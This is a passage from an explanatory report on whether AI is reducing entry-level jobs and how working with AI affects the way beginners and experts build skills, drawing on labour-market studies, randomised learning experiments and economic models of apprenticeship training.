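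Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less attractive to hire. Jobs that people can do from home are also often the ones AI can do. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in June 2026 that remote work can explain 64% of the increase in unemployment among young graduates, according to a passage quoted by IntuitionLabs. Using online career profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

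Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and found the opposite. The link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work shrank. Since the method was nearly identical, the disagreement probably comes from the data, including how each source decides who is junior, but nobody has resolved it yet. The two causes may also work together, because firms that had moved their work online were later more likely to adopt AI.

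A general hiring slowdown could hurt beginners even without any change in occupations exposed to AI. In what the economists Rodgers and Kassens call a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. This hardly affects experienced workers who have jobs, but it makes it hard for people without a job to find one. Rodgers and Kassens still attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries.

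A slowdown of this kind explains why young people do badly in general, but it explains less well why they do worse in occupations exposed to AI. It could still contribute to that gap, because more people enter exposed occupations at 22 or later, after a degree, so early-career numbers there depend more on current hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree, where the difference in entry age is smaller, and found a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations.

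### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not employers use it. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not is a more direct test. Two large studies, one in the United States and one in Denmark, made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, revised May 2026), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the online career profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. To identify firms that had adopted generative AI, they searched almost 200 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", which appeared in 603,152 of them. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 advertisements for people who would build generative AI into a firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter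 if it had posted at least one. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted AI. They made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

Junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. From the start of 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally, and again found a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%. The fall was larger in junior jobs highly exposed to AI and came mainly from reduced hiring.

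The obvious objection is that the firms that adopted AI are unusual. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About a quarter are in the information industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Almost half of their junior staff were in occupations highly exposed to AI, more than twice the share elsewhere. If large technology companies stopped hiring graduates for financial reasons, they might be mistaken for firms that replaced graduates with AI.

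Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors and seniors within the same industry and quarter, so a slump in junior hiring throughout the technology sector should not affect the result. They also looked at unexpected interest-rate changes before 2022 and found that junior employment at firms that later adopted AI did not react more strongly than at other firms. They then aligned firms by the date of their first AI advertisement. Junior employment had shown no unusual trend before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

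These tests make it less likely that the effects of interest rates or the technology slump are being mistaken for those of AI, but they cannot rule out every other explanation. A company might restructure, advertise for an AI specialist and freeze graduate recruitment as parts of one plan, in which case AI would not be the reason for every lost job.

Hosseini and Lichtinger report that adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implies they would have, which they describe as a reduction of about 80%. They calculate this percentage from the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15, so their reduction is closer to 25%. This part of the analysis also measures the change in the number of hires, not the percentage change, so a general slowdown that cut hiring by the same percentage everywhere would look worse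 at large firms. The 9% fall in employment does not have this problem.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began falling surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring someone costs less than dismissing them later. If those firms expected too much of AI, the fall could be temporary. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the ADP figures every month, instead considers the declines before 2024 likely to have other causes. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline in occupations exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

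In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, law, accounting and customer support. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and training.

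Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2% on the earnings and hours of workers who used chatbots. Their result is a strong objection to attributing every decline in an exposed occupation to AI, because the same decline appeared in Denmark without any link to adoption.

The data end in December 2024, before AI agents that could carry out long tasks were widely used, so the study doesn't capture their effects since then. Its comparison group also used AI. About 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. If every firm cut junior hiring because it expected AI to improve, a comparison between adopters and other firms would show no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem about all such studies.

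However, the 9% fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found in America had already appeared by mid-2024, so the end date does not explain the conflicting results. The definition of adoption may matter more. Most Danish employers in these occupations had encouraged staff to use a chatbot, which is a much smaller step than hiring a specialist to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The American estimate may also still include something peculiar to large technology-minded firms. A study that measured both kinds of adoption in one country would help to decide between these explanations.

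### Why broad surveys find little

Studies of the whole workforce have generally found little sign of disruption. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear sign that AI had changed the mix of occupations in the American workforce since ChatGPT appeared. This is good evidence against mass unemployment from AI, and it agrees with the first of the Stanford facts.

But it could not have detected the decline among beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the ADP data, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in those jobs is less than 0.5% of all jobs. Hiring of older workers or ordinary changes between industries could easily hide that loss.

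Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group in Washington, looked at unemployment instead. They compared workers with high and low exposure on five measures. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, only two showed statistically significant differences, and those were small. Unemployment figures can show whether exposed workers are losing their jobs. But in these figures people are usually classified by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not appear under any occupation. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed. Because the fall in entry-level jobs comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of it.

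The broad studies and the payroll studies can both be right, because AI could have a small effect on the labour market as a whole and a large effect on the few hundred thousand people who try to enter a profession each year.

### The claim that technology firms halved graduate hiring

The popular claim that large technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019 comes from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks online career profiles. SignalFire found that these companies hired over 50% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2019, and 25% fewer than in 2023.

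The two percentages imply that about two-thirds of the fall in hiring between 2019 and 2024 had happened by 2023. If the companies hired 100 graduates in 2019, they hired about 50 in 2024. That is 25% fewer than in 2023, so they must have hired about 67 that year.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused any of the fall before then. The figure for 2023 also reflects the pandemic, higher interest rates and the large layoffs that followed the technology sector's hiring boom. From 2022, a change in American tax law stopped companies from deducting the cost of software development immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ. AI may have contributed in 2023, but annual totals can't show how much. Only about a third of the fall clearly came after ChatGPT's first year, and even that part has other possible causes.

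Measuring from 2019 therefore exaggerates the role of AI. The Stanford study avoids this by starting in November 2022, and its result does not depend on the technology sector. The estimated shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations stayed at about 19 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, and was about 17 points when they left out technology firms.

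### Whether the lost jobs would have formed experts

If the gap remains without computer occupations, most of it must come from other kinds of work. Besides customer service representatives, the most exposed fifth includes receptionists, office clerks, bank tellers and telemarketers. Losing such a job can be a disaster for someone who needs it, but few of these jobs lead to the expertise that AI developers pay for. The 19% gap therefore measures lost opportunities for young workers, and only part of it reflects damage to the supply of future experts.

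The table compares occupations by their exposure and by whether beginners normally become experts through them. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022 | Whether the junior job forms experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | Highest fifth | Clear decline | Seldom, beyond the firm's own products |
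| Software developer | Highest fifth | Large decline | Yes, this is the main route |
| Paralegal | Highest fifth | No separate figure | Sometimes, but most lawyers enter through law school |
| Lawyer | Second highest fifth | Few are this young | Yes, in the first years of practice |
| Physician | Second highest fifth | Almost none are this young | Yes, in hospital residency |
| Home health aide | Lowest two fifths | Growth | Seldom, for the skills AI developers buy |

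Software is the clearest case of a profession employing fewer beginners. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply, while employment of those over about 35 has grown. Junior developers learn by fixing small bugs and having senior colleagues review their code, and AI now does much of that work. Other explanations for the decline are also strongest in software, because the technology sector had the biggest hiring boom and the tax change affected it most.

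The Stanford study provides very little evidence about law and medicine. Americans usually finish law school at 25 or later and medical school at 26 or later, so the results for workers aged 22 to 25 mostly exclude both professions. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the second most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 6 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. The second most exposed fifth includes lawyers and physicians, but also shop supervisors, graphic designers and estate agents, so the figure can't be applied to any one occupation.

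Other evidence shows no sign of a collapse in junior legal work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of Danish legal professionals. This could change within a year or two, because a law firm can quickly cut its intake of junior lawyers once it decides that AI can review documents. Entry-level jobs in medicine are better protected. In the United States, the number of residency posts depends largely on hospitals and public funding, and nobody can practise independently without supervised training. AI may change residents' daily work, but it is unlikely to remove their posts soon.

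The evidence that AI is reducing entry-level jobs is strongest in software, where AI depends less on experts because programs can test code. In law and medicine, developers still need experts to write rubrics and notice dangerous omissions, but there is little evidence so far that junior jobs are disappearing. The loop Al-Dahle describes requires a profession in which junior jobs are disappearing and AI still depends on experts. Accounting may come closer to this than software, law or medicine, since accountants are among the workers most exposed to AI and learn much of their judgement on the job, but the Stanford study does not report results for young accountants separately.

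The content of junior jobs may be changing too. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to identify the tasks in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT appeared, tasks with high AI exposure became less common in AI adopters' advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. Senior tasks did not move into junior jobs to replace them. The evidence for the decline in exposed junior tasks is only moderately strong. If the decline is real, some of the remaining junior jobs offer less routine practice without offering more advanced work, which could affect how well people learn when AI does part of the job.

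Students may also give up on a profession before any employer turns them away. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025, 62% of the departments that answered reported fewer undergraduates in computing. The survey counted departments rather than students, so it doesn't show how far enrolment fell. First-year enrolment at American law schools, by contrast, rose by about 8% that year, according to the American Bar Association. Law schools tend to attract more applicants when other graduate jobs are scarce, so this growth may partly reflect the same weak market. Students who avoided computing in 2025 would have graduated in about 2029, and firms that want junior developers again by then will have fewer to choose from.

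## Whether people who work with AI still become experts

A beginner who gets one of the remaining junior jobs may learn less from it if AI does the tasks that beginners used to learn from. Researchers can't judge this from the quality of the work, because the tool may have contributed more to a good draft than the person did. They therefore measure how well people perform without AI. In some experiments, people who had used AI did better when they later worked without it than people who had never had it, and in others they did worse.

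### A three-month trial with patent lawyers

The closest test of learning on the job took place in American law firms. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, gave some patent lawyers an AI writing assistant for three months and then tested all the lawyers without it. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and the other six researchers work for Google. They chose patent work partly because it takes years to learn. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what its owner can stop others from copying, and a badly chosen word can make them useless in court.

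A Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes the experiment's design. The researchers invited 24 firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. They randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use InFlow, an unreleased Google AI assistant, and 43 to a control group that kept using its usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a passage, add new text, find inconsistencies, or criticise a draft as an editor or a patent expert might.

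The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes after about 10 days and again after about 90. Only the first group could use AI. Attorneys at a separate firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90. The 10-day gain equals a rise of about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers. Junior lawyers, defined as those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior lawyers.

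At the end of the trial, every lawyer also reviewed an AI-written patent application without using AI. The application contained many errors of substance and style. The lawyers had to correct the claims and four other parts, and write five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses. In such reviews, patent lawyers look for words like "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow an owner's rights. Experts who train AI do much the same work when they find the mistakes in a plausible answer.

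Seniors who had worked with AI did 0.45 standard deviations better on this review than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, juniors who had used AI received more strong scores and more weak ones than juniors who had not. The newsletter The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) gives an average gain of 0.32 for all lawyers. This fits the other figures, since a gain of 0.45 for the 67 seniors and zero for the 24 juniors would average 0.33.

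Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). AI brought the juniors' drafts closer to the seniors', but only the seniors seemed to learn from using it.

### How firm the difference between juniors and seniors is

The trial does not show that AI made junior lawyers worse. It also can't show with any confidence that they learned less than the seniors, because only 24 juniors completed the review, 7 of them in the control group. If scores vary by about one standard deviation in each group, a rough margin of error for the effect on juniors is:

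margin = 1.96 × √(1/7 + 1/17) = 0.9 standard deviations

The true effect on juniors could therefore be a gain as large as the seniors' or a serious loss. The same calculation for the 67 seniors gives a margin of about 0.5, slightly more than their gain. Statistical adjustments, such as those for differences between firms, can narrow both margins. The split among juniors is based on the scores of 17 people, and two attorneys who graded the same work often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

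Autor had hoped for a bigger study. His preregistered plan, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants and had them review drafts at the beginning and the end. The trial's three graded tasks included the final review but not an initial one, so the researchers could compare the two groups at the end but not measure how much each lawyer had improved. Random assignment makes large groups similar at the start, but groups of seven and seventeen may easily differ by chance.

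Some of the seniors' gain might also come from extra review time. Lawyers had four hours for the second draft and the review together, so anyone who finished the draft faster with AI could spend longer on the review.

*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Completion rates were similar in the AI group (69%) and the control group (67%), which makes the dropouts less of a problem because it is less likely that AI drove people out.

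Google supplied the tool and paid for the study, and the law firms had an interest in keeping Google as a client. Blind grading protects the scores from most of that influence. A bigger limitation for the question of future experts is that even the juniors were working lawyers, some with several years of practice, and no one in the trial had started the job with AI already doing the drafts.

### Experiments in which people learned less

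In a randomised trial at Anthropic, programmers who could use AI while learning a new software library did worse on a later quiz, taken without AI, than those who could not. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All wrote two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help.

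The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished the programs only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups differed most on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them what the quiz tested. This is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code mainly need to find its errors. But the quiz came right after a single short session, so it can't show how much either group would know after a year of using Trio.

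AI can also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. Some participants had AI help for about ten minutes and then had to work without it. After losing the help, they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout.

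Ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a mathematical skill. The group that got help had practised less on that kind of problem, and had probably also got used to quick answers. Neither effect may last long, and a single experiment like this can't show a lasting change in anyone's character. But a junior who uses AI all day might rarely work without help for long enough to recover the habit of persisting. Lawyers and programmers learn much of their tacit knowledge from problems they can't solve at first, so if they give up early they could miss some of that knowledge as well as the answer.

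### Experiments in which people learned more

In a randomised experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont, students learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest could use the web, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then answered questions without help.

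Students allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, with about 63% of answers correct instead of 56%. A week later, in a longer test without AI, they were still 0.27 standard deviations ahead. Only 69% of them had used AI. If being allowed to use it made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who did was about 0.36 standard deviations in the first test.

Contractor and Reyes found a likely reason: students with access to AI spent 10% less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. In that group, 44% asked AI to explain difficult ideas and only 16% had it draft text. They also enjoyed the task more. However, students who had been allowed AI while learning broke the rules more often during the test, which could have raised their scores. Learning facts about carbon capture for a week is also much easier than learning to notice that a contract will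 cause trouble.

Law students also benefited from AI in a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota. Those who used it early on later did better without it than those who had not. Daniel Schwarcz, who discusses the research in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, thinks lawyers already know how to use AI well because they learn to question witnesses and ask for counterarguments, and can treat a model's answer the same way. Law students have begun to learn these skills, which may be why early use of AI helped them.

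Some evidence from ordinary work also suggests that people can learn while using AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still handled customers' problems faster than before they got it. The employer introduced the tool in stages, not at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. Customer support also depends heavily on knowing the right answers to common problems, which people can learn by reading good suggestions.

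### Answers, explanations and effort

The experiments' results are more consistent when grouped by what the AI did for people. People tended to learn more when it mainly explained things and less when it mainly did the task.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with a standard chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving solutions, or with only their books and notes. Students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam that followed. Students with the hint version solved even more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

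People also learn more from an AI's explanation when they try the problem first. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether people attempted practice problems before or after seeing an explanation from AI. Those who tried first learned the most, but even those who saw the explanation first learned more than people who saw only the correct answers. An attempt presumably shows people which step they don't understand, so they know what to look for in the explanation.

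Similarly, programmers in the Anthropic study who had AI write most of the code scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it mainly about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65% or more. Liu and colleagues found the largest declines among people who had asked for direct answers. But participants in these two studies chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious or more able. The Turkish trial is better evidence because the researchers decided who got answers and who got hints.

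Prior knowledge matters partly because it affects how people use AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals. The experts more often broke a task into parts, directed the AI and examined its output critically, while the novices more often handed over the task, copied the result and checked it only superficially. A senior patent lawyer can learn from an AI draft by comparing each claim with how she would have written it, but a junior lawyer may not know enough to make that comparison.

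General experience may not be enough to judge AI's work in an unfamiliar field. The programmers in Anthropic's trial knew Python well but had never used Trio, so they couldn't easily tell whether the AI's code was good. An experienced lawyer who used AI to move into a new field might have the same trouble. But students in the Middlebury experiment knew little about their topics and still learned from AI, because they had a short text to read and expected a test. Beginners can evidently learn from AI if the task makes them try to understand the material.

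### Why people choose the answer

People have less reason to ask for an explanation at work than in an experiment about learning. Ma and colleagues found that people tended to finish less of the task when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. A junior with a deadline and a manager who measures finished drafts will both tend to prefer the faster way. The Signal reports figures from OpenAI showing that, six months after their companies adopted its tools, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. The people with the least prior knowledge were using AI the most, although message counts don't show whether they were asking for answers or explanations.

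Grades can reward the same choice. In a randomised trial at Bocconi University in Milan, which The Signal also describes, 1,053 first-year students analysed a business case in 45 minutes. Access to ChatGPT raised their average score from 2.09 by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning gave students a wider range of ideas but slightly lowered their scores. A teacher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that ChatGPT was more useful than the training.

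People may also fail to notice that they aren't learning. Issues in Science and Technology warns of an "illusion of understanding" among professionals early in their careers, whose work improves faster than their grasp of it. In a trial that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. People could easily misjudge AI's effect on their learning too.

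*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment on how AI advice affects people's judgement. Without AI, participants suspended judgement 35% of the time instead of committing to an answer. When AI advice appeared automatically, they did so only 1% of the time, even though the researchers had made the advice almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people more careful, but still much less careful than those without AI. The researchers concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity".

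If that is right, employers could prevent some of the harm by rewarding juniors for understanding their work. But real AI advice is usually correct, unlike the advice in the experiment. *The Capability Transfer* points out that accepting such advice can be the sensible choice every time, even though a beginner who always accepts it never gets the practice that forms expertise. A junior lawyer gains some skill by spending three hours on a clause that AI could draft correctly in a minute, but her employer pays for those hours and she may use the skill at another firm.

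Better AI could make this problem worse. *The Capability Transfer* models people as gaining expertise only through unassisted practice on work the tool cannot do. As the tool improves, less of that work remains, and what remains is likely to be harder and less suitable for beginners. The assumption that only unassisted practice teaches is probably too strong, since the Middlebury students learned with help. It is more plausible for judgement that people develop by making mistakes and finding out why.

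### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced people can lose a skill they no longer practise, while beginners may never acquire it. The best-known evidence of loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen.

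The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they were using AI for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is probably too large to be chance. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

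But this study was not randomised, and the centres were busier in the later period. They carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, 74% more than in the earlier period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI arrived. AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. The study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lost.

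The table sets out which of the studies concern existing skills and which concern new ones.

| Study | Participants | Skill | Randomised | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers | Existing for seniors, developing for juniors | Yes | Seniors better, juniors unclear |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers | New | Yes | Worse |
| Liu and colleagues | General participants | Mostly existing | Yes | Worse, and gave up sooner |
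| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students | New | Yes | Worse after answers, about equal after hints |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | New | Yes | Better |
| Minnesota trial | Law students | Developing | Yes | Better |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | Existing | No | Worse than before AI |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer-support agents | Existing and developing | No | Faster than before AI |

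The loop Al-Dahle describes depends on people failing to acquire skills. Today's experts will retire whether or not AI weakens their skills, and the supply of experts shrinks only if too few beginners become good enough to replace them. In the equation from Catalini and colleagues, d, the rate at which existing expertise disappears, rises when experts lose their skills, and less new expertise forms when beginners learn less.

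The equation counts hours of routine work, W, but an hour in which AI does half the task may teach only as much as half an hour used to. Suppose that γ is 0.3, as it might be in a field that people learn mostly by doing, and that nobody has simulated practice. If AI halves the useful practice in a junior job, the formation of new expertise falls to:

0.5^(1 − 0.3) = 0.62

That would reduce new expertise by 38% even if no junior jobs disappeared. This assumes that beginners learn nothing in the other half of the hour. The fall could be much smaller if they used that time to study the AI's explanations.

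Loss of skill could still cause trouble sooner than a failure to learn, because it affects people who are supervising AI now. A doctor who has stopped noticing small adenomas would be less useful to her patients and to a developer who wants her to mark an AI's mistakes. But a period of regular practice without AI might restore her skill, whereas someone who never learned to recognise an adenoma would have to be trained from the start.

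None of the randomised trials has tested whether people who start a career with AI become experts, because none lasted longer than about three months. The evidence on beginners comes mostly from single sessions with a quiz or exam. It shows that AI can reduce what people learn from a task, depending on how they use it. It can't show whether small losses add up over five years or whether people make up for them once a job demands more. Hospitals or law firms could find out by randomly assigning some new trainees to do a share of their cases without AI and testing all trainees' unaided skill each year.

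### When researchers don't understand their own papers

The same problem affects people at the frontier of a field, including theoretical computer science, where researchers prove what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Doctoral students traditionally learn the subject by spending months stuck on a proof. AI can now find many such proofs, so a student can publish a result without that struggle.

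The committee that chooses papers for STOC 2027, one of the field's leading conferences, considers this a serious problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions and make every submission public under the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

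The two previous editions received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. AI is a likely cause of the increase, but submission counts don't measure how many authors understand their papers. A researcher who uses AI to prove three theorems a year and studies each proof carefully may understand more of the field than one who spends the year on a single proof.

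Having to explain a proof on video gives authors a reason to study it after AI has found it. This could have some of the benefit that students get from asking for explanations. But the video is a limited test of expertise, because an author can rehearse an explanation, perhaps with AI's help, and because explaining a finished proof takes less skill than finding one or noticing an error in it. If only one author appears, viewers also can't tell what the paper's other authors learned. One of them could be a student who contributed only a prompt.

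Hiring may have a stronger effect, since young researchers write papers largely to get jobs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A student would then gain more from knowing three papers thoroughly than from writing a fourth. Interview questions are also harder to rehearse for than a video. The committee can ask what would happen if one assumption in the proof were false, or why an easier method fails, if its members understand the subject well enough to judge the answer.

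## How fewer beginners become fewer experts, and how long it takes

A hiring committee can test a young researcher's understanding only if its own members have learned the subject thoroughly. Other professions also rely on experts to train and judge their successors, and do most of the training in paid junior jobs. Beginners take up experienced colleagues' time and can leave as soon as they have learned the job. Employers have trained them anyway, largely because beginners did useful routine work while they learned.

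### How beginners pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for general skills, which are as useful to a competitor. If one bank spends years training an analyst, another bank can offer her a higher salary because it has no training costs to recover. The analyst has good reason to pay for her own training, but few people in their twenties have the money. She can't easily borrow it either, because a lender can't inspect or repossess tacit knowledge.

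Beginners fund their training through their work. *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers her salary and training, so the firm can accept the risk that she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses money on her from the first day and may still lose her to a competitor.

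Each firm can gain by cutting its own junior posts, even though all firms lose if they all do so. In an invented example, ten law firms each train one beginner, at a cost of $100,000 in salary and partners' time. Her routine work used to bring in $120,000, but AI now does most of it and she brings in $40,000, so training her costs the firm a net $60,000. Once trained, she is worth $90,000 more than her pay to whichever firm employs her. Half of the new experts stay at the firm that trained them, and half move to one of the other nine.

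If all ten firms train beginners, each ends up with one new expert on average and gains $30,000. A firm that stops training still attracts half an expert on average from the others, so it gains $45,000, while the other nine gain only $25,000 each. Each firm gains $15,000 more by stopping, whatever the others do. If they all stop, there are no new experts and no firm gains anything. Before AI, these firms didn't have this problem, because each made $20,000 on a beginner before she could leave.

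If more than two-thirds of the new experts in the example stayed, each firm would gain by training even without the routine work. Some large employers see a danger in cutting junior posts. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, who called the idea of replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. Little evidence exists yet on how AI changes what firms spend on training. *Automation in the Wake of GenAI* (Gschwendt and Schilter, 2026) concludes that firms adopting generative AI are likely to shift this spending, with possible effects on early careers.

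### When training survives automation

Garicano and Luis Rayo, of the Kellogg School of Management, modelled this bargain in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In their model, a beginner can leave at any time with what she has learned and stays only because there is more to learn. An expert who taught her everything in the first year would lose her labour in the second, so the expert teaches gradually.

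A simple version of the model shows how gradually. Let X be the yearly output of a fully trained person and r the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future. All output during training goes to the expert. With s years of training left, the beginner compares leaving now, with whatever she can already produce, with waiting s years to earn X. She stays as long as her present output is no more than:

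X × e^(−r × s)

The expert keeps her exactly at this limit. If training takes T years, the expert's total gain in today's money is:

gain = T × X × e^(−r × T)

Longer training gives the expert more years of the beginner's work, but the beginner has to know less during those years or she would leave. The expert gains most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the discount rate, so 10 years at a rate of 10%. At the start, the beginner can then produce 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 37%, of full output. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/e rule" because the expert teaches the first 37% free and the rest in exchange for labour. They also find that this arrangement makes apprenticeships longer than is efficient.

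Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to the model. AI creates a floor, because a beginner who knows less than AI has no work to offer in exchange for training. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI

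If the ratio is above e, training takes as long as it did before AI and is guaranteed to be at least as profitable, because the expert was already teaching the first 37% free. A floor below that level removes only work that the beginner would never have sold. If the ratio is below e, the expert has to teach more for free and has less left to sell, so training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end it altogether.

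The table applies the simple version with a discount rate of 10%. An expert without AI produces 100.

| Floor set by AI | Output of a fully trained person | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's gain, if 100 before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 94 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 49 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 199 |
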